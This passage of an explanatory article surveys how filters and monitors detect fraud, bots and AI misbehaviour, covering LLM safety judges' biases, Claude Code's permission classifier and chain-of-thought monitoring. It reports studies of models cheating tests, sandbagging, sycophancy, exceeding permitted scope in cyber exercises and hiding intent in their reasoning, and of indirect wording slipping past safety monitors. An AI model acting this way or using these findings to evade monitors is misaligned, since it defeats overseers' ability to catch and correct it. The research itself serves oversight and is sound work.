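Proofpoint concludes that behaviour has become a "weakening signal", and two behavioural checks did fail here. None of the senders had written before, so a filter had no history to compare with, and the messages had no repeated content for it to match. Enquiries from strangers are also normal for estate agents, who depend on them for business.

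But the shared request is itself a pattern of behaviour, and a monitor covering the whole company could have detected it. Suppose the company gets 1,000 enquiries from strangers in a week, and 2% of honest enquirers propose a video meeting. It would normally get about 20 such requests, give or take 4 or 5. The campaign's 30 requests would bring the total to 50, far outside the normal range, and 60% of the requests would be fraudulent. If 10% of honest enquirers proposed a meeting, the campaign would raise the total from about 100 to 130. That is still unusual but might reflect a new advertisement, and only 23% of the requests would be fraudulent.

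These shares are invented, but they show that the pattern's value depends on how rare the request is among honest people. The pattern also takes time to appear. If the monitor raised an alarm only after 15 extra requests, about 15 agents would already have received an invitation. A filter that followed each link to its final destination could act sooner. Several links to the same unrelated site would also be much stronger evidence than several requests to meet.

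The intent-based method that Proofpoint sells as an alternative examines the request, which is itself a behavioural signal, so the disagreement is partly about terms. The article gives no error rates for this method or for the filters it criticises. The FBI figures in the article (more than 22,000 complaints involving AI and nearly $900 million in losses in 2025) do not measure whether behavioural filters have become worse. The campaign is good evidence that a filter should not depend on sender history or repeated wording, but it doesn't show that conduct in general has become less informative.

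### Accounts that change too little or too much

A monitor can also compare an account with its own past. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, write a Twitter account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. A second string records whether each post contains text, links, hashtags or images, but not what it says. The method cuts the strings into segments and measures how much they differ. One of its measures uses file compression:

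distance = ( C(ab) − min(C(a), C(b)) ) / max(C(a), C(b))

Here C is the compressed size of a segment, and ab is segments a and b joined. Suppose a and b each compress to 40 bytes. If ab compresses to 44 bytes, the distance is 0.1, because b mostly repeats a. If it compresses to 76 bytes, the distance is 0.9.

People's accounts mostly changed moderately. Some bots barely changed, while others changed abruptly, possibly because their owners had found a new use for them. The table compares the method with others by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the true positive rate. A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1.

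| Accounts to find | Behaviour change | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 32,056 bots among 74,829 accounts | 0.86 | Botometer, with over 1,000 features: 0.92 |
| Accounts in 32 influence campaigns | 0.88 | Matching activity times: 0.76; shared hashtags: 0.56; shared retweets: 0.53 |
| 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT | 0.94 | Matching activity times: 0.99; shared retweets: 0.99; shared hashtags: 0.34 |

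The ChatGPT bots wrote fluently, but two simple checks caught nearly all of them because the bots shared the same content and posted at times that set them apart from people. The same checks did much worse on the influence campaigns, which used a wider range of tactics. Measuring change worked better on those campaigns on average, although its score varied from 0.71 to 1.00 between them. Campaigns that employ real people are especially hard to detect.

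The test was also easier than the task would be in practice, because the classifier judged each account after learning from labelled examples of the others, including accounts in the same campaign. Accounts changed in similar ways within a campaign but not across campaigns. The score of 0.88 is therefore better evidence that the classifier can find the remaining members of a known campaign than that it can discover a new one.

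### Social accounts run by language models

In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses three kinds of evidence: profile details; the order in which an account posts, retweets and replies; and scores from two detectors of machine writing. It was 98.5% accurate on the same ChatGPT bots and 97.5% accurate on BotSim-24, a dataset with simulated accounts run by language models. The researchers also tested each kind of evidence alone.

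| Evidence | Accuracy on the ChatGPT bots | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile details | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts, retweets and replies | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Machine-writing scores | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |

Classifiers did as well with profile details alone as with all the information together, or slightly better. That could easily result from how researchers assembled the data. In the ChatGPT test, the human accounts came from collections made years before anyone found the bots, and the profile details include the date an account opened, so a classifier could score well by telling old collections from new ones. In BotSim-24, the simulation software may have left its own marks on the profiles.

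The researchers also report that accuracy on the ChatGPT bots falls to 91.9% without the detector's "behavioral channel" and to 95.6% without its "textual channel". These names are misleading here, because the behavioural channel includes the machine-writing scores and the textual channel reads profiles instead of posts.

The 55% on BotSim-24 is more informative. It is close to guessing, and suggests that a language model can produce an ordinary-looking sequence of posts and replies. But the measure was crude. It reduced each account's activity to a string built from three letters and recorded how well the string compressed. It left out who replied to whom, which accounts acted together and what they asked people to do.

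### Accounts with no past and people with unusual habits

Many behavioural signals depend on a history, which new accounts and new products lack. Zhang and colleagues note that a product with few reviews forms a small star-shaped network, in which each reviewer connects to the product and little else, so there are hardly any shared reviewers to count. A fake group can then dominate the early reviews. Their detector, designed partly for this situation, reached an overall accuracy of up to 89.8% on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A site could instead give new accounts less influence until they build a record, but that also delays honest newcomers.

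AI agents may make it easier to build up an account's history. A person who wants to age 1,000 accounts by hand has to keep posting from all of them for months. An agent could do this work in parallel, with varied hours and plausible replies. That would remove most of the labour, but the accounts would still need months to age, as well as phone numbers and internet addresses. Signals that depend on scarce resources or on the harmful step should therefore remain more reliable than signals that only measure whether an account's activity looks human.

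Stronger behavioural signals often require more surveillance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Yelp could use internet addresses, locations, session logs, mouse movements and clicks. A filter that judges wording can discard a message after scoring it, but a behavioural monitor has to keep records on all users, most of whom are honest. Outside researchers usually can't see these records, so a platform's accuracy claims are hard to check.

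Unusual behaviour is also common among honest people. Someone abroad might well write to an estate agent at 2:58 a.m. in the agent's time zone, and a traveller might review a whole trip in one evening. In the Yelp data, flagging everyone who posted more than three reviews in a day would catch at least 75% of the 8,033 people with filtered reviews, or about 6,000. It would also catch up to 10% of the 32,684 others, or nearly 3,300. At these rates, if only 1% of reviewers were fake, about 93% of the people flagged would be honest.

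Evidence from groups can reduce such mistakes, but it creates others. Members of a family or students in a hall of residence may share an internet address and like the same things. Fraudsters can also create suspicious patterns around someone else. He and colleagues warn that if Amazon banned every seller with bought reviews, some sellers might buy fake reviews for their competitors. They suggest making suspected products less visible in search results instead, which would remove much of the profit from cheating and do less damage when the suspicion is wrong. But an honest seller might never find out why sales had fallen, and so would have no reason to appeal.

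## Language models as monitors: the effect of style on their verdicts

A platform that suspects an account still has to work out what the account's messages mean, and staff can't read them all. Many platforms now give this work to language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes this change, which is happening as Perspective API, an older service that scored comments for toxicity, goes out of use. Platforms write their policy in plain language, and the model interprets it for each message.

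### From instruction to verdict

An LLM monitor receives an instruction and the material to judge. The instruction describes what counts as harmful and what form the answer should take. The material may be one email, a whole conversation or a list of an agent's tool calls. Suppose the instruction asks whether a message is harmful and allows only "yes" or "no". The operator can turn the model's probabilities for these two words into a score:

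score = P(yes) / ( P(yes) + P(no) )

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 6% and "no" 90%, the score is about 0.06. The model would normally answer "no", but a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would flag the message. Other monitors ask the model for a rating, or have it write an analysis before giving a verdict.

Operators can set a monitor's threshold using harmless examples. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran each monitor on 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts and chose the threshold at which it flagged 1% of them.

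A naive Bayes filter scores each word separately, but a language model interprets the words together. An operator can tell the model to flag any request to change where a payment goes, and it could recognise the Grand Rapids request in almost any wording.

Chance and Chang tested a harder case, slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The same word can express pride or contempt, so a list of banned words can't separate the two. The researchers compared four general-purpose models with four systems built for moderation, and found that the type of system explained little about how it handled reclaimed slurs. They argue that good decisions require a judgment about context that definitions in the instruction can't provide.

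Unlike a filter that counts words, a language model has no list showing how much each word contributed to its verdict. It responds to the whole text at once, so tone and layout can influence a verdict that should depend only on content. Researchers test for this by changing a text's presentation, keeping its content fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. Most of these tests use a model as a "judge" that grades the quality of answers or papers, not their harmfulness.

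### Formatted answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers to judge. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other was formatted with Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share where it preferred the plain one. A second set paired an answer with a longer version that added detail but no new facts.

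| Judge | Bias towards formatted answers | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. On average, they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time on the same pairs, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs and people, the 57% could easily be wrong by 10 points or more, but an error of that size would not explain the gap between people and the most biased judges.

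The judges did recognise large differences in substance. When Soumik cut one answer to about 40% of its length, all five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Formatting also seems to matter less when one answer is clearly right. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three newer models choose between a correct answer in plain text and an incorrect one with professional formatting. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 97.6% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B, the weakest judge, 91.2%. Invented citations had a larger effect. When the incorrect answer included them, Opus's accuracy was 78.8% and Gemma's was 51.0%.

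### Research ideas in different styles

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by using grander or more confident language. Others changed the idea itself, by adding a flaw, removing its support or adding useful detail.

The study used three measures. The style bias index is the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a neutral paraphrase of it. Random variation between the two scores also raises this index, so it may overstate the effect of style. The substance recognition rate is how often a judge scored the stronger of two versions higher. The adversarial win rate is how often a strong idea in plain language outscored a weak one in persuasive language.

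Across four general-purpose judges, the style bias index averaged 0.566 points. The judges recognised the stronger version 50.4% of the time, and preferred strong, plain ideas to weak, persuasive ones 55.4% of the time. But the judges differed widely. Depending on the background literature they received, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the strong, plain idea 85% to 94% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 1% to 25% of the time. Size doesn't explain this difference, since the much larger Qwen3.5-27B preferred the strong, plain idea only 52% to 63% of the time.

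A model can have a low style bias index and still be a poor judge. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.078 in one setting, but it never gave the stronger idea a higher score. Similarly, a monitor that passed every message would be unaffected by style but would catch nothing.

Human annotators found that about 93% of the restyled versions they checked kept the original substance. Because the rest did not, a few of the score changes may have been justified.

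### Proficient writing and confident writing

In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether any improvement in writing makes a model more favourable. They used 504 papers submitted to an AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four ways without changing its scientific content: in the English of a native writer, in the English of a non-native writer, with high confidence, and with low confidence. Six models then reviewed each version separately. The table shows how often each version received the higher score; the remaining cases were ties.

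| Reviewer | Native style higher | Non-native style higher | Confident version higher | Cautious version higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% | 19% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% | 17% | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 55% | 19% |

None of the differences in proficiency was statistically significant. But when told to give weight to linguistic style, three reviewers preferred the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the other, which shows that the rewrites contained differences models could detect.

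This is good evidence against assuming that fluency alone sways language models. But even the non-native versions were grammatical and suitable for publication. They differed from the native versions in vocabulary, idiom and sentence structure. The study therefore doesn't show how a model responds to the misspellings and broken grammar that were once signs of fraud.

Confidence had a much larger effect, significant for all six reviewers. They preferred the confident version 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

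Much of this effect seems to come from a penalty for excessive caution. The original papers had 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones had 13.6, which put the cautious versions much further from normal academic writing. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Hedging can also weaken what a paper claims, and an automatic check of factual consistency rated the cautious versions lowest of the four. Some of the penalty may therefore have been a response to changes in content rather than style.

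### From judging quality to detecting harm

A model that gives confidently written papers higher scores will not necessarily find a confidently written fraud less suspicious. It might even treat forceful language as a sign of pressure. To find out, researchers need to vary the wording of harmful texts without changing their purpose, make the same changes to harmless texts, and have the monitor judge each text on its own. If a style lowers all suspicion scores equally, an operator can lower the threshold by the same amount without losing accuracy. A style weakens the monitor when it moves harmful texts into the range of scores that harmless texts usually receive.

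Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 model answers, half of them harmful, then on the same answers rewritten in three ordinary styles. Human annotators labelled the new versions almost exactly as they had the originals. In one style, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%, while Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. Another style slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. There were only 50 harmful answers, so HarmBench's increase represents 12 answers.

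Results for one monitored model may also not apply to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges validated on one model's outputs were less accurate on other models' outputs, and that many performed close to chance.

Karne's study is larger and more relevant to camouflage. For each of 647 harmful chatbot requests, it compared versions that stated the same aim with varying explicitness. LLM judges checked every set of versions, and people checked a sample. The table shows how many requests each monitor flagged with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

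| Monitor | Indirect wording | Direct wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

A pass from Llama Guard 3 is good evidence that a request is harmless if harmful requests are blunt (the likelihood ratio for harm is about 0.06), but it is hardly any evidence if they are indirect (0.86).

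The monitors also missed more requests when the chatbot they protected, Gemma 4 31B, was more likely to answer. It answered only 12 of the requests when the wording was blunt but 340 when it was indirect. It usually refused the requests that monitors caught most easily, so a monitor's overall catch rate overstates how much protection it adds.

The monitors seem to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm in itself, just as the phishing detector PhishingV3 seems to have relied on urgency and open demands. Karne tested this by changing Qwen3Guard's internal state while it processed indirect requests that the chatbot had answered. Shifting that state towards the pattern typical of blunt requests raised the share of requests flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text hadn't changed. A shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is strong evidence that bluntness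 influenced the verdicts, but only for one monitor.

### A direct test of misbehaviour monitors

These requests came from people, but an overseer of AI systems needs to judge what a model does. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of model responses. Each pair has one harmless and one misbehaving response to the same task.

The responses cover three kinds of misbehaviour. Some openly break a safety rule or exceed the model's permissions. Others show sycophancy or bias, such as following a misleading hint to a wrong answer. The rest involve specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how someone checks its work instead of doing the task properly.

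The researchers report a miss rate, which is the share of misbehaving responses that a monitor passes, and a false alarm rate, which is the same as the false positive rate. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less usually raised more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The fitted trend was

false alarm rate = 0.49 − 0.42 × miss rate.

On this trend, a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour also flags about 41% of harmless responses. It is therefore only about twice as likely to flag a misbehaving response as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.41). The best monitors did considerably better than the trend, with GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast among the most balanced. False alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use, because each harmless response in the test came from a task that had also produced misbehaviour.

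When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for a flag, the monitors missed fewer open violations but raised many more false alarms. The requirement did little to help them detect sycophancy and bias, and they missed many cases whichever instruction they received. The researchers suggest that this kind of misbehaviour may be spread across a response, with no single passage to quote.

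The benchmark does not vary style, so it can't show how many misses were due to presentation. The researchers also focused on inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. Some labels are uncertain because, for general questions, they relied on earlier annotators' preferences between two answers to a harmful request, and the preferred answer may not always be harmless.

Training a small monitor, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on all the available data, which included no specification gaming, still left that miss rate at 70%.

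### Criteria and warnings

An operator might try to reduce the influence of style by giving a judge explicit criteria. Soumik had judges score each answer on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. On 400 comparisons, the judges' agreement with human preferences changed by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict worked better. It lowered the bias towards formatted answers from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, although both biases remained large.

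A warning about a specific bias can also help. When Yin and colleagues warned judges about appeals to authority, accuracy on the pairs with invented citations rose from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma 4. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while asking Claude to critique its own first verdict corrected 28. In these critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as invented but still called its verdict unbiased.

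A general warning was less successful in Ji and colleagues' study. When they asked Qwen3.5-4B to consider the influence of style, its style bias index rose from 0.639 to 0.746, and it chose strong, plainly written ideas over weak, persuasively written ones 77.3% of the time, down from 90.0%. Warnings may work best when they name a particular cue and the judge can check the answer. A monitor reading a payment request often can't check, because the email doesn't contain the facts it would need.

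### Removing or describing the style

Soumik recommends removing a text's formatting before a model judges it, or telling the model to ignore the formatting. Ordinary software can delete headings and bold type without changing any words. Having another model rewrite the text is riskier because it can remove evidence of harm.

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) measured how much of a message's toxicity signal remains after a language model rewrites it. When asked to make messages more professional, Llama-3.1-8B changed 63% of the tokens and kept only 28% of the signal. When asked to correct only the grammar, it changed 3% to 6% of the tokens and kept nearly all of the signal. An operator who rewrote every message to sound more professional before screening it could therefore make abusive messages look acceptable.

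Rewriting an answer may also fail to fix a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 student mathematics answers that a judge had badly misgraded. After researchers rewrote the answers in a standard format, the judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. The researchers chose these answers because the judge had failed on them, so the result does not measure the effect of style in general. It does suggest that in these cases the judge mainly struggled to follow the students' reasoning.

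Ji and colleagues left the text unchanged and trained a second model to describe its style to the judge. This raised the substance recognition rate from 50.4% to 75.9% and the adversarial win rate from 55.4% to 89.9%. The style bias index fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501. When a general-purpose model wrote the descriptions instead, the index rose to 0.999, which the researchers interpret as overcorrection.

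### Better judges and better training

More capable judges tend to be less biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax, one of the stronger judges. But MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when researchers reversed the order of the answers.

Using several judges can also help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that bias fell as the number of judges increased, and that adding a second judge helped most. But averaging can't remove a preference that most judges share. The mean bias towards formatted answers among Soumik's five judges is still +0.53. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges did not do meaningfully better than its best member, because the judges' errors were highly correlated.

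Karne got larger improvements by training Qwen3Guard on different wordings of the same requests. The table shows results for new requests. The harmful ones are indirect requests that the chatbot answered.

| Training | Harmful indirect requests flagged | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

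The second monitor had seen indirect wording only in harmful requests, so it learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Training on harmless requests with the same indirect wording largely corrected this. The third monitor still flagged 9% of harmless requests that contained an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4% before training.

The choice of harmless training examples matters a great deal. Karne also trained a version on harmful requests in their original wording and many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. This version flagged only 4% of the harmful indirect requests, apparently because it had learned that indirect wording was safe.

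### Judging an action without its explanation

A monitor can avoid some effects of style by not reading the text that might influence it. Anthropic uses this approach in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a classifier checks the agent's tool calls and can block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tool results. If the agent describes a deletion as routine tidying, the classifier isn't given that description. The classifier's fast first stage answers yes or no, and a second stage reasons at greater length only if the first flags the call.

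According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on real use and a miss rate of 17%. These rates would give a flag a likelihood ratio of about 208, far above the ratio of 2 on the trend in AutoMonitor-Bench, although the two tests used very different cases. The rates don't show how much of the classifier's performance comes from hiding the agent's explanations from it. Measuring that would require testing the same classifier with and without the explanations.

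*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. It found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not check file edits.

People may not be better monitors than language models. In 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users had approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most requests were probably safe, but such a high rate suggests that approval had become a habit. Anthropic also reported that the automatic system matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

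Hiding the agent's words has a cost, because they may include a plan or an admission that explains what an ambiguous action is for.

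## Watching AI agents: actions compared with written reasoning

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much worse a monitor performs when it can't read an agent's reasoning (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). They were training a new OpenAI model to write code and rewarding it when the code passed a set of tests. The model found two cheats that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making it skip tests. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. One version saw only the agent's actions (its tool calls and final outputs), and the other also saw its chain of thought.

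| Cheat | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor that read the reasoning was almost as precise as the one that saw only actions. About 77% of its flags matched one of the two cheats, compared with 81% for the actions-only monitor. Some of the remaining flags may have correctly identified other kinds of cheating.

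This looks like the opposite of the pattern in spam and reviews, where behavior was usually better evidence than wording. On Yelp, for instance, reviewers' behavior identified filtered reviews much more accurately than their wording did. Here, the agent's written reasoning raised the true positive rate by 35 percentage points.

### What actions leave out

An action, like a request in an email, is strong evidence of harm when it rarely occurs in honest work. Honest programming rarely involves wiping a company's backups, for example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the model, reports that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without reading the agent's reasoning.

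Other misconduct looks like ordinary work or an honest mistake. An agent that writes code to satisfy the tests without solving the problem may have misunderstood the task. Sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test, produces the same wrong answers as a lack of ability. When an action is equally likely with or without misconduct, its likelihood ratio is 1, and only evidence about the reason for the action can help a monitor tell the two apart.

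An agent's chain of thought can show whether it considered the limits it broke. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, AISI tested whether Astra attacked only the targets it was supposed to. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In a subset of runs where this was more likely, Astra always discussed the permitted scope in its reasoning, yet often went beyond it. A monitor that saw only the actions might have concluded that Astra had overlooked the limits. Astra also often considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be simulated, so AISI couldn't tell whether it would behave the same way in a real system.

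### Three kinds of test

A test of two cheats in one training run is narrow. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes a broader study, with 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In each evaluation, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did.

| Kind of evaluation | What the researchers do | Question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
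| Intervention | Change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and compare the answers with and without the change | Did the change influence the answer? |
| Process | Choose a problem with few possible solutions, such as one that requires certain theorems, and have experts list them | Which steps did the model take? |
| Outcome-property | Choose a property of the output that they can measure reliably, such as whether code cheats on a test | Does the output have this property? |

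The researchers also varied what the monitor could see. It received the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. They scored its answers with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that tosses a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

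Unlike the Matthews correlation coefficient used for the phishing detectors, g-mean² doesn't depend on how common misconduct is. This makes models easier to compare, but it can obscure how many alerts are false alarms. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% scores 0.89, and so does one with rates of 99% and 10%. If 0.1% of cases involve misconduct, 8.3% of the first monitor's alerts are correct, compared with 1.0% of the second's.

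Chance can also distort intervention tests, because nobody can directly observe whether a hint influenced a particular answer. The researchers have to compare how often the model gives the hinted answer in 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without it. If the rate rises from 20% to 80%, the hint accounts for about three-quarters of the hinted answers. But if the hint has no effect and the true rate is 50% either way, chance will still produce a rise of at least 10 percentage points about a quarter of the time. The test would then count a monitor as wrong for correctly finding no influence.

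Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that misclassified cases had produced an apparent decline in the original study. Scores on a sandbagging test fell late in one training run, but in many of the cases counted as sandbagging, the model was not sandbagging. The researchers now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether an effect exists and the rest to calculate the score. Under this rule, too few valid cases remained late in the run to report a score.

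Guan and colleagues also distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought to reflect all the significant reasoning behind an answer. If a model left out "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication, its written reasoning would be incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact could still follow it. An omission matters for monitoring only if it concerns the property the monitor is meant to predict.

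### What the tests found

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Most of the models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's own models, were fairly easy to monitor, but scores on one test of sycophancy were very low. The monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench also missed many cases of sycophancy.

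The choice of questions probably accounts for part of the advantage of reading the chain of thought. Process tests favour a monitor that reads the reasoning, because the final answer to a mathematics problem may not reveal which theorem the model used. Intervention tests do too, because the monitor has to determine why an answer changed. Outcome-property tests make a fairer comparison, since the property is in the output itself. The cheating that Baker and colleagues studied was an outcome property, and reading the chain of thought still helped a great deal.

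Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. To separate this effect from model size, the researchers pretrained a family of models using amounts of computing power that spanned a hundredfold range. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more internal computation for each word it writes, so it may be able to leave more of its reasoning out of the text.

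Using the smaller model this way requires more computing power for each answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once. One medium-sized model was well off the trend, possibly because of ordinary variation between training runs.

The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The model could still see its earlier reasoning, and it wrote a new chain of thought before replying. The monitor became more accurate when it read this new reasoning, especially if the original reasoning was short, and repeating the question helped further. A monitor that saw only the replies improved less. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in the new reasoning. It calls these results preliminary because the researchers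 tried only a few kinds of question.

### Why reasoning can reveal more than a message

An agent's written reasoning can be better evidence than a spammer's email, and the difference between the agent's replies and its reasoning suggests why. A spammer has reason to make an email look ordinary to both the recipient and the filter. A model's replies also have readers, and training has rewarded replies that readers like. But developers have mostly not rewarded the chain of thought for how it looks. Training strengthens reasoning that leads to a successful answer, whether or not it would alarm a monitor.

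The chain of thought is therefore more like a thief's private notes than the emails he sends. The Grand Rapids emails gave almost no sign of the fraud, but notes written to plan them would probably have mentioned it. If this explanation is right, the value of evidence depends less on whether it is words or actions than on whether someone had the motive and ability to disguise it.

If this is right, reading the reasoning should help less when training rewards reasoning that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues found that, under strong pressure of this kind, a model kept cheating but hid its intent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors can miss misconduct when little besides the model's reasoning would reveal it.

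Weaker pressure may do little damage. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially harmed monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found the evidence largely reassuring. The reviewer judged that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

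*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tries to explain why training damages the chain of thought in some experiments but not in others. Its framework compares what training rewards in the output with what it rewards in the reasoning. The two conflict if, for instance, cheating earns the most points but mentioning it in the reasoning loses points. The model can then score best by cheating without mentioning it. A reward for tidy punctuation in the reasoning would create no conflict.

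If a model can complete a harmful task without writing any reasoning, a monitor can judge only its actions, even if the model disguises nothing. The advantage of reading the chain of thought therefore depends on both how far a model can shape its written reasoning and how much reasoning it needs to write down.

### Control over the reasoning

In early 2026, models seemed to have little control over their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March, measured this "controllability" by giving models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Across 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks, the models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Many models wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still didn't follow it afterward.

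Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores slightly.

The test measures the ability to deceive a monitor only indirectly. A model that can't keep its whole chain of thought in lowercase might still be able to leave out one incriminating sentence, and a model that follows such formatting rules perfectly might be unable to solve a hard problem while disguising its reasoning. OpenAI presented the test as an early warning and concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time.

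The warning came within six months, when controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI calls the increase significant and reports that, unlike in earlier models, control grew during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that there was no significant direct pressure on the reasoning and that architectural changes do not explain the increase. Control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, but the cause is still under investigation.

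### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also ran its monitorability tests on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In the main comparison, between Astra and Sol, nobody encouraged either model to avoid detection. Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra, although reading the reasoning was still more useful for monitoring both models.

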